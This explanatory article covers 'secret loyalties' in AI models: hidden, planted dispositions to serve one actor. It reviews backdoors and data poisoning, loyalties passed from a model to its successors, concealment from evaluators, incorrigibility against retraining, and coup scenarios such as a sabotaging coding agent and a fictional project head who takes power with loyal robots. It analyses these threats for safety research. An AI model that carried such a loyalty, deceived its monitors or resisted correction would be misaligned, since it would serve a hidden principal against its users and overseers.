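# Secret loyalties in AI systems and the covert concentration of power

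## What is a secret loyalty?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model has a secret loyalty if it has a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person, company or state while appearing to serve everyone who uses it. Researchers call the beneficiary the principal. The idea emerged in 2025 from work on coups, out of concern that a small group could one day seize power using AI systems that everyone else believes are neutral. So far the discussion has mostly concerned language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants.

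*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, opens with an imagined case set in late 2028. AI agents write roughly 95 per cent of the new code at the leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers previously had to compromise one codebase at a time, but a handful of coding agents now write for nearly everybody, so the officers tamper with the training data of one of them. The agent still works well for its customers, but in software that shows signs of being American, it leaves slightly more security holes than it otherwise would, few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code. Nobody at the AI company notices for nine months, and by then nobody can tell the sound code from the compromised code.

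This fictional story is useful because writers on this subject disagree about whether the agent in it is secretly loyal.

### How a model comes by its behaviour

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to the text it receives. Developers set these numbers through training instead of writing them by hand. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller and mostly private sets of examples and ratings to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Developers do it during post-training, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it afterwards. A system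 prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model's operator puts before every conversation. It changes what the model does without changing the weights.

A security tool can flag a malicious line that someone has added to ordinary software. Planting material in a model's training data, known as data poisoning, instead leaves a change spread across the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne say this is why tampering with a model may be harder to find than tampering with a program.

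Computer scientists were studying backdoors well before anyone wrote about secret loyalties. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a set trigger appears, such as a word, a date or a situation. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, gives the example of a model that writes vulnerable code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2026. The attacker has decided in advance when the model misbehaves and what it then does. With a secret loyalty, Kwon argues, the attacker gives the model a goal ("advance X's interests") and leaves the model to work out which actions serve that goal.

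### The definition and the quarrels over it

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), gives the most careful definition so far. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, condenses it: a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The definition has four requirements, which are a specific principal, intention, the advancement of interests, and non-disclosure. The literature is divided on three of them.

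The principal must be a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also counts offices, so a model could be loyal to whoever is president of the United States. A backdoor that makes a model print an insult has a trigger and a hidden behaviour but no principal, so it is not a secret loyalty.

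The meaning of "advancing someone's interests" is less obvious. The same essay gives the example of a principal who cares about animal welfare and two models that both promote it. The first model cares about animals for their own sake, while the second promotes their welfare only because it wants to serve the principal. Only the second counts as loyal, and the two would behave differently if the principal lost interest in animals. The essay also describes three forms that a loyalty might take. A model may work out what the principal wants and pursue it at others' expense. It may do better work, or drop its usual restrictions, when it believes that a task comes from the principal. Or it may think too well of the principal and trust his word too readily.

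Kwon is reluctant to count a mere fondness as a secret loyalty. Researchers have made models that name the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country, but Kwon sees a large gap between that and a model that covertly reasons about how to help Britain. His stricter standard is more useful, because many models speak too warmly of somebody, and a term that covered all of them would not be very informative.

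The requirement of secrecy has at least three versions. Kwon and colleagues require only that operators, auditors and users have not been told about the loyalty. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the loyalty must be difficult to uncover, either because the available tests fail to find it or because company rules and practical barriers keep competent examiners away from the evidence. An unannounced loyalty that an afternoon of testing would expose meets only the first standard. In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee instead describes concealment from other legitimate actors, "including the AI developer". This seems slightly inconsistent with his own ranking of suspects, which puts the leaders of AI companies at the top along with states. If a chief executive orders the loyalty, the developer in one sense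 knows about it. The wording therefore works only if "the developer" means the organisation as a whole, including its staff, board and security team, rather than the person who runs it.

Definitions differ most on whether a secret loyalty must be intentional. The abstract of Kwon and colleagues' paper doesn't require intent. It defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. Banerjee's 2025 essay excludes anything that arises by accident in training, while *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* includes accidental loyalties. On its account, a badly designed reward could leave a model devoted to its company's chief executive though no one intended it, and something similar may explain why Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering. The essay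 therefore separates the question of whether someone put the goal there from the question of whether the goal is loyalty to a principal, though most writers treat them as one.

It seems right to separate a loyalty from its origin, if only for a practical reason. An examiner who finds that a model favours the chief executive has found a disposition, but would need access logs and interviews to learn who, if anyone, wanted it there. The origin affects the danger, since an unplanned loyalty has no plotter waiting to use it, but it does not change what the examiner has found. On this reading, a secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, and deliberate insertion is its most worrying origin.

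Banerjee and Aarne sort hidden tampering into three grades: systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors, and sophisticated secret loyalties. They reserve the last term for models that scheme for the attacker, which means covertly pursuing the attacker's goals across all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. When they wrote, they judged that existing models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, so by their usage no secret loyalty could yet exist. They attributed the difference between the grades to the model's capability, not the method of attack. They suggest that the same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might lead a much stronger one to pursue the attacker's goals strategically.

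By that standard, the coding agent of 2028 has only a backdoor. *AI Integrity* lists a model that recognises American government code and inserts subtle flaws as an example of a basic backdoor. Banerjee's essay from the year before had used almost the same example to illustrate a secret loyalty, and his later essay again uses the term for loyalties that appear only on certain topics. The cases form a continuum, and the texts draw the line between backdoors and secret loyalties at different points, though not because of any new fact about models.

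### How widely it activates and how freely it acts

Kwon and colleagues describe a loyalty by two properties, each a matter of degree. Activation breadth is the range of conditions that activate the loyalty, from a narrow trigger fixed by the attacker to any situation the model judges relevant. Action-space breadth is the freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from a single action the attacker chose beforehand to whatever the model judges best. Combining the extremes of the two properties gives four cases.

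| | The attacker has fixed the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates rarely** | When a certain marker appears in the code, the model adds one particular security flaw that the principal knows how to exploit. | The model behaves normally until it reads a password. From then on it works out for itself how to help the principal. |
| **Activates everywhere** | Whatever the conversation, the model works in the same slant in favour of the principal's company. | The model considers every task as a possible opening for the principal and takes whatever step would help most at a tolerable risk. |

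A fixed-trigger backdoor belongs at the top left, as long as it serves someone. A broad loyalty, which resembles a human agent in place, belongs at the bottom right. According to Kwon, a model with a broad loyalty has to know who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice when a situation offers an opportunity, judge whether acting now would be prudent, and pick a suitable action. A backdoor needs none of these abilities because it works more like a reflex.

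Most realistic cases lie between the corners. Banerjee's later essay imagines a case in which the principal is Kim Jong Un and the target is Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude stays helpful and harmless on 99 per cent of queries, but on questions about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions, it nudges the user towards North Korea's point of view. The trigger is a whole subject area rather than a password, and the model has some latitude in how it phrases the nudge. Banerjee calls this a narrow loyalty, one that acts in few situations and in more or less set ways. The coding agent of 2028 is nearby on the plane. Its trigger is broad, because most of what its customers write is American software. Its action is fairly fixed, because it only leaves security holes, though it has to find a plausible place for each.

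Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use a single scale where Kwon and colleagues use two dimensions. The scale runs from the fixed-trigger backdoor through the narrow loyalty to the full one. A model with a narrow loyalty favours a specific principal under a private activation condition and otherwise behaves like the original model it was made from. The condition can be a situation rather than a word. In the small models they trained, it was evidence that the user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if the user acted on them. A single scale is adequate when the range of activating conditions and the range of possible actions grow together. It cannot represent the password case, where the activation is as narrow as possible but the choice of action is unrestricted.

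This matters because the password case is one that troubles Banerjee. He worries most about the outer edges of the plane, where at least one of the two breadths is close to its maximum. A model that waits years for one phrase and then uses all its abilities for one person has, by any ordinary measure, a narrow trigger and very large consequences.

### Bias, open obedience and open misuse

Political bias is the related problem that people most often mistake for loyalty. A model trained on lopsided material may repeat a government's views on every subject without tracking what that government wants. If the government reversed its policy, the biased model would keep repeating the old line, while a broadly loyal model that was informed of the change would adopt the new one. Banerjee and Aarne rate bias the least concerning of their three grades for a different reason, because it is not concealed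 and an evaluator who keeps asking about sensitive topics will see it. (They add that getting people to agree on what counts as neutral is a separate problem.) The bottom-left case in the table is hard to tell from bias on either ground, because a fixed slant does not adapt to the principal and anyone can measure a slant that appears in every conversation. If it is a loyalty at all, that is because somebody put it there to serve a beneficiary, so intention becomes relevant again, at least in this case.

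A singular loyalty is an open arrangement in which AI systems obey one leader or a small group above the law and institutions. The term comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report on how a few people could use AI to take over a state. In one of its examples, an army replaces soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict. The arrangement is public, so a parliament or a newspaper could object to it before the robots are deployed. Kwon and colleagues make the same distinction between open and secret loyalties. When a developer writes a preference for some actor into its model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might be able to deal with it. A secret loyalty is meant to escape all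 three, so they call for technical remedies.

Open misuse needs no loyalty in the model at all. Davidson and colleagues describe a situation in which a handful of executives or officials have sole access to the most capable systems and direct them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into networks. The systems do as the user says. Such people might well use a helpful-only model, a version that its developer trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Their plans may be as secret as any plot, but the model has no hidden preference for them over the next person at the keyboard. (The word "open" refers to the model in this case and not to the conspirators.)

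A model that becomes helpful-only when it reads a certain password is a borderline case between open misuse and secret loyalty, and the definitions handle it badly. Banerjee's 2025 essay says that this is not a secret loyalty, because the model has no lasting, concealed preference for a particular actor and would obey anybody who typed the password. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* counts a model that drops its restrictions for its principal as loyal, and mentions a password as one way for the model to recognise that principal. If only one person knows the password, a model that obeys the password and a model that uses it to recognise its principal would do the same things in practice. If the password leaks, they would differ only if the loyal model has another way to tell who is typing; otherwise both would obey the thief. They also differ during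 the long periods when nobody types anything, because only a model with a standing goal has a reason to act then.

### Where the idea came from

In a report published in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that three things would make coups easier once AI surpassed human experts: secret loyalty, singular loyalty and exclusive access to powerful systems. They compared a secretly loyal AI to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. They thought such an AI would most likely be secretly loyal to executives at leading AI projects. They were fairly relaxed about the present, writing that the deception researchers could train into a model at the time was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. They worried about what would happen once AI systems took over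 the work of building AI systems.

Banerjee's first essay followed that October and drew heavily on the Forethought report. In 2026 researchers worked on the subject as both a security problem and a machine-learning problem. Banerjee and Aarne worked on the security problem and treated a secretly loyal model as a breach of integrity, the branch of information security concerned with unauthorised changes. In machine learning, Kwon explained why existing work on backdoors would not be enough. Lamerton and Roger built models with a narrow loyalty to test whether auditors could find it. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

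Few people write about secret loyalties, and many of them are connected. Kwon thanked Davidson and Roger for comments on drafts of a post, and Banerjee thanked Davidson, Kwon and Lamerton in a later essay. Agreement among them is therefore rather weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, and much of their work is essays and posts that were not peer reviewed. The group has begun to grow. Lamerton and Kwon lead a research stream on secret loyalties at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Apart Research held a Secret Loyalties Hackathon on 24–26 July 2026. A participant described the hackathon in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* as inspired by the Kwon paper.

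## How could a hidden loyalty lead to a seizure of power?

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from this dependence to make the case that AI could help a few people take over a state. The paper argues that soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to win over people who will probably say no, and any one of them may report him.

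Advanced AI could remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Forethought describes systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's work. If such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, AI companies could probably run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, each working day and night. A ruler with that workforce would no longer need anyone's consent, but he would still need the machines to obey him when his orders were illegal. He might get this openly, through a singular loyalty, if he were strong enough to override the objections. If not, he would have to get it secretly, and that part of the argument requires two more premises.

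A conspirator can use a hidden loyalty to corrupt a whole AI workforce at once. Human plotters recruit one person at a time, and each new recruit might reveal the plot. But every copy of an AI model runs on the same weights, so a loyalty in the weights is in every copy. A few compromised models could supply all the workers an institution uses.

A hidden loyalty can also pass from one model to the next. AI companies increasingly use their models to build new ones. A loyal model inside a company could give its successor the same loyalty, and that successor could do the same, until a later model is deployed in a drone or a ministry. This is why Forethought worries about models that never leave the company, where a hidden loyalty might seem harmless. It also means that an army's inspection of the systems it buys could come too late, however careful it is, because loyal models would already have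 built those systems and could put great effort into getting them through the tests.

Secretly loyal machines could carry out a coup even if they made up only part of the army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### Project Prometheus

Forethought illustrates how this could happen with a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government puts the most advanced AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, which is meant to build superintelligence and use it for national security. Its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, has very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

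As superintelligence gets closer, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Reeves orders his AI workforce to build this loyalty into the new systems, and each generation passes it to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because the project's abilities are far beyond theirs. Soon the armed forces are using drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot override the robots, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

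Reeves starts with a worry, not a plot, and then finds that he has the means to act on it. Forethought thinks that many people who might seize power would be opportunists like him, who act only because they have the chance.

The order of events also matters, because Reeves gets the obedient machines first and the hidden loyalty afterwards. Replacing staff with obedient software could pass for an ordinary management decision, but it removes the engineers who might have noticed the later order or refused to carry it out. The story also makes things rather easy for Reeves. His project has no serious rival, its systems spread through the armed forces without a competing supplier to check them, and the remaining human soldiers do nothing.

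### Three conditions

Banerjee's later essay lists three conditions that must hold at the same time before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model. The model must be able to hide it from the developer and other legitimate overseers. The model must also have the ability and the position to act on it in an important way.

Training may teach a model something other than what the attacker intended. Researchers fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models went on to endorse violence and claim that AIs should enslave humans, although the examples had nothing to do with either. In the Kim Jong Un case, the attacker might end up with a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, or one so broadly malicious that everybody notices. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will hinder attackers.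 He cites two sets of experiments, one by Lamerton and Roger, in which the loyalties worked as intended and did not affect the models' other behaviour. He thinks attackers can already meet this condition, or nearly can.

That seems right for narrow loyalties like theirs, but too generous for the kind a coup would need. A model that has to recognise when to act in a constitutional crisis would face circumstances very different from its training, where misgeneralisation is most likely.

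Banerjee is least certain about concealment. Human spies can think in private and pass notes, whereas a developer can read much of the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and can deny it unmonitored channels. Banerjee compares the model to a sleeper agent who must wear an EEG at all times while a team watches his thoughts for anything suspicious. He expects the developer's advantage to shrink as models become more capable, and some recent evidence suggests that it is already smaller than developers would like. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The misaligned models were not loyal to anyone, but the result is a reason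 to doubt that such evaluations would detect a secret loyalty.

Banerjee proposes three thresholds for the ability and position a secretly loyal model would need to seize power: automating AI research and development, superhuman persuasion, and meaningful control of robots or other physical systems. He suspects that crossing any one would be enough. He expects automated research to come first, and he thinks the model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time while passing its loyalty to successors, and to act only once it had enough leverage. He calls the persuasion threshold fairly speculative, and he regards physical control as realistic but possibly a long way off.

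The claim that any one of these abilities is enough needs a qualification. A model that trains its successors can spread a loyalty, but to seize power, a descendant must eventually control weapons or sway the people who do. Automated research is therefore enough by itself only if it also leads to the other two abilities. Forethought thinks it may, because AI that speeds up AI progress could make all the dangerous capabilities appear at around the same time.

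### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on the automation of AI research and development, but they measure different things. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, grades work by how much of it the AI does. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the results. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least does large chunks under close direction. Anthropic did not find Claude working fully autonomously in any of the work it measured.

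OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). By March 2028 it hopes to have an automated researcher that can set its own research questions. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. OpenAI says that agent running time was still below human labour before June. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that these figures measure how long agents run, and many agents can run at once, so three workdays of running time need not contain three days' worth of research.

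METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

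Anthropic went further on 10 November, stating in an amended prospectus that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the prospectus was describing the progress Anthropic expects, not the capabilities of Mythos 5.2 alone.

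There are several reasons to be careful about calling the doubling a sustained one:

- The result depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that develops its own successors.)
- Outsiders cannot fully check it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give, and that METR's own team had some disagreements.
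- The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than the judgement calls that research also requires.
- Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Measured progress has not even clearly doubled, so either people overestimate the help or something else limits the pace.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to his summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Some acceleration is now hard to deny, but the claim that it amounts to a lasting doubling is based on roughly one year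 of one company's scores.

For the coup argument, speed matters less than how much of a successor model's construction goes through the current model and who checks that work. A loyalty could pass to a slowly built successor just as well as to a quickly built one. Pistillo and colleagues call the delegation of AI research to AI agents "handoff", and they look separately at doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

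AI companies have handed most of the work of developing models to AI systems, and nearly as much of the reviewing. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, and AI systems also help to generate and filter training data and to supply the reward signal, which measures how well a model performs during training. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore see at most about 0.0001 per cent of the agents' activity. They also found no published test of how reliably the human reviewers catch problems. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff still decide whether to take the most consequential steps.

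*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is about misaligned agents rather than loyal ones. It describes a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with bad goals influences training so that its more capable successor shares them. A loyalty could spread the same way once someone had put it into a model. The one reassuring part is that people still make the big decisions, and Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives and chief scientists among them. This is a safeguard against an AI pursuing its own goals, but it is less reassuring against a secret loyalty, because company executives are the people Forethought suspects most in that case.

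AI has therefore not crossed Banerjee's research threshold, which requires a model to train its successors autonomously. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the companies as expecting to reach it in 2027 or 2028. But a model may be able to pass on a loyalty without meeting that threshold. If it writes the code and prepares the data with little human review, it already has access to the places where a loyalty would have to be inserted. Figures on code and running time don't measure whether today's models have the skill to use that access without the remaining humans noticing.

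### Weapons, robots and advisers

In April 2025, according to Forethought, military AI systems only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. The systems were not autonomous or common enough for someone to stage a coup, even by hacking them. This description is now a year and a half old and may be out of date. Forethought expects competition between militaries to make them more autonomous and more common, because an army that holds back on automation may fear losing to one that does not.

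Robots are also some way from replacing soldiers, so the threshold of physical control looks unmet. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and might cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced, but adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Low operating costs would not help a plotter much if the robots could not hold a building.

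A secretly loyal model could also help with a coup without having a physical body. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the army is still mostly human, but most of its members rely on the same AI system for strategic advice because it is better than its competitors. A group of officers hacks the system and uses it to tell all military personnel at once that a coup has broad support in the forces and is nearly complete. The officers then take the key government buildings without serious opposition. Forethought points out that someone to whom the system was secretly loyal could do the same without hacking it.

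This route depends on persuasion, about which there is a little evidence. Pistillo and colleagues mention a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and the people it was helping chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. The trial was also about research judgements, where an expert may have little reason to distrust a helpful assistant, whereas an officer would have a very good reason to distrust software that suddenly recommended treason. The result does suggest that an adviser can steer people on matters where they are not on their guard, though it would be a stretch to call this superhuman persuasion.

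### Retraining and memory

Developers keep training their models, and each round of training might wear a loyalty away. Banerjee imagines a year-long training run in which an attacker inserts a loyalty in the ninth month, so that it has to survive three more months of legitimate training. He concludes that the attacker would need to make the model incorrigible, meaning that it resists attempts to modify it, including changes to its values. Inserting the loyalty at the very end wouldn't fully avoid the problem, because companies keep updating their models after release. The attacker would also find an incorrigible model hard to correct if it had misunderstood what he wanted.

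Passing the loyalty on to successors avoids part of this difficulty. A loyal model that helps to train the next one can insert the loyalty afresh, so its own loyalty does not have to survive. But each handover can fail. If each one succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that the loyalty gets through five handovers is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and the chance for ten is about 35 per cent.

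The 90 per cent figure is made up, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. A capable model could check whether the loyalty had taken hold and, if not, try again. A principal who still ran the company, like Reeves, could simply repeat the order. An outsider who had gained access once and then lost it could do neither. The objection about retraining therefore applies more strongly to a one-off intrusion than to a plot by the people in charge.

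A reader of Banerjee's essay objected that the idea of loyalty is hard to apply to applications built on language models, because they don't have continuity in the way that people do. A model by default starts each conversation with no memory of previous ones, whereas a human spy remembers whom he serves and what he did last week.

A model does not need memories to stay loyal to someone. The loyalty is in its weights, so it is present at the start of every conversation, just as a tendency to be polite is. Memory matters more for a long plot. A model meant to wait years for the right moment would have to judge from the information in front of it whether that moment had come, and its many copies would have to reach the same answer. This is less of a problem when the principal gives the signal himself, as Reeves does.

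Developers are also giving agents ways to work together for longer. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a famous math problem. Agents that can do this must have some way to track a shared task, whatever each of them remembers. The memory objection is therefore a fair reason not to imagine a model as a patient human conspirator, but it does little to weaken the coup argument, which requires only a standing disposition and an order.

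### What else a coup needs

The most serious objection concerns what happens after the robots obey. The scenario ends when Reeves surrounds the White House and declares himself head of state. Congress, the courts, the state governors, the police and foreign governments would still have to decide whether to treat him as one. Forethought's own remarks about past coups suggest that these decisions matter a great deal. Small forces won when other forces stayed out, and coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. An officer who stays in his barracks has judged who will win, and perhaps who ought to, and a column of obedient tanks will influence that judgement but not settle it.

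Forethought argues that AI could also replace the people whose cooperation a new ruler needs. If machines can do the work, strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force, and even the ruler's original supporters become dispensable. This argument works well for a society that has automated nearly everything, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few battalions would be enough. Partial automation might let someone take the capital, but holding the country without human support seems to require nearly full automation. Between those two levels of automation, a usurper would still depend on human soldiers, officials and workers, much as past usurpers did.

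A seizure of power could also be gradual. Forethought describes an executive coup in which a head of state gets exclusive use of a vast AI workforce and wins landslide elections with its help. He uses it to watch the population and prosecute selected opponents, then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and takes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, few people are in a position to stop him. A secret loyalty could help with such a takeover by making widely used systems work slightly worse for everyone but him, or by giving his opponents bad advice. For much of the process, people would still have to vote for him and carry out his orders, so he would need the systems to be persuasive as well as loyal.

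## Who could insert one, and why would they?

Making a model secretly loyal requires access to its training, enough skill to change it without visibly breaking it, and a reason to take the risk. Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. Forethought focuses mostly on the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The table below combines the two lists. The accomplices column is an inference from their descriptions of access, since neither work rates how many accomplices each attacker would need.

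| Attacker | Access | Skill | Motive | Accomplices | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company leaders** | Authority over the whole company, including its security rules | Can order others to do the technical work | Power over the state, the company or public debate | Several engineers now, perhaps none once AI does the research | Prosecution and loss of the company, if anyone is able to investigate |
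| **Technical staff** | Direct access to data, training code or weights | High, within each person's speciality | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign state | Few or none, if nobody reviews the work | Dismissal, prosecution, civil claims |
| **Foreign intelligence services** | Hacking, recruited staff, suppliers, public training data | Very high | Espionage, sabotage, military advantage | Their own officers, and often an insider | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
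| **Home government** | Legal powers, contracts, appeals to national security | High, with the company's help | Keeping or extending power | Officials and usually company staff | Courts, legislature and voters, while these remain independent |
| **Terrorist groups** | Mostly public training data | Low to moderate | Promoting a cause, disabling military systems | Few, for a crude attack | Military retaliation, prosecution |
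| **AI systems acting for themselves** | Their own work on a successor's training | Depends on the model | Preserving their goals | Possibly other copies | Retraining or shutdown |

Banerjee and Aarne's list leaves out the home government. They wrote with American national security in mind, and the nation-states they describe are foreign ones that want to undermine American AI. The US government appears mainly as a customer and a defender, although they mention "domestic capture" as a danger when discussing political bias. A home government might not have to break in. Forethought points out that heads of state and military leaders could demand access to the best systems on national security grounds, and that employees would find it hard to stop them.

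Terrorist groups look like the weakest candidates. Banerjee and Aarne consider them moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed, because they would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware and theft pay better, though they do consider a scheme in which someone makes a model too optimistic about certain shares and buys them before its users do. But the schemer could not be sure that traders would follow the model at the right moment, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

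An AI system acting for itself doesn't fit neatly among those who might insert a secret loyalty, since it would serve no person, company or state. Banerjee and Aarne include it because it could tamper with its successor's training, though they doubted that models at the time could do this.

### Why the rankings differ

Forethought says that leaders of AI projects "present the greatest risk". Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only moderately likely. In later solo work, Banerjee ranks company leaders and states together at the top. None of these rankings is based on a count of past attempts to insert a loyalty.

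The two analyses largely answer different questions. Forethought asks who could use AI to take over a state once AI surpasses human experts and does most AI research. Banerjee and Aarne ask who is likely to tamper with American AI in any way, including crude sabotage and political bias. They point to states because states have the motive, the resources and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. A foreign state could do enormous damage with a loyal American model, but it would have great trouble making someone it controls president. An American executive or president is much better placed to take power. One can therefore consistently think that a foreign intelligence service is the most likely to attempt tampering and that a chief executive is the most likely to end up in power.

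Forethought considers senior leaders separately, while Banerjee and Aarne treat executives as a type of insider. Banerjee and Aarne profile an insider as an employee with limited individual access who has reason to fear prosecution, yet they say senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Forethought is right to separate them, because such a person has little in common with a disgruntled engineer, and a single rating of "moderately likely" for both is not very informative.

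As Banerjee and Aarne point out, junior researchers who work on training handle the data and the weights every day, so nobody finds it odd when they do. A chief executive who suddenly wanted to edit a dataset would attract attention, at least while there were people around to notice.

Banerjee's later ranking assumes that there may soon be few such people. He expects leaders to be among the last whose jobs AI replaces, so they would remain after most of the staff had gone. He also expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. Public evidence only partly supports this forecast.

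### How automation removes the accomplices

A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model today would have to ask somebody to build it. According to Forethought, this takes a lot of technical work, and anyone involved could refuse, resign or talk. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Staff can get in the way, as some Theranos employees did when they took their doubts to regulators and a journalist.

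If a plot needs 20 accomplices and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of talking, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With two accomplices, it is about 90 per cent. These numbers are made up, and a careful plotter would choose people he trusted, but the example shows how much he gains by needing fewer people.

Forethought gives an example that, like the story of Reeves, starts without any secrecy. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow instructions as long as they are legal. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity, and wins. The system will carry out orders that are unethical but not illegal, and Forethought thinks these could include inserting a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI systems.

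An order to insert a secret loyalty might be legal, because the law is unsettled. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases they expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether that act covers employees who subvert a model using access they legitimately have. An AI system that refuses only clearly illegal orders might therefore have no reason to refuse this one.

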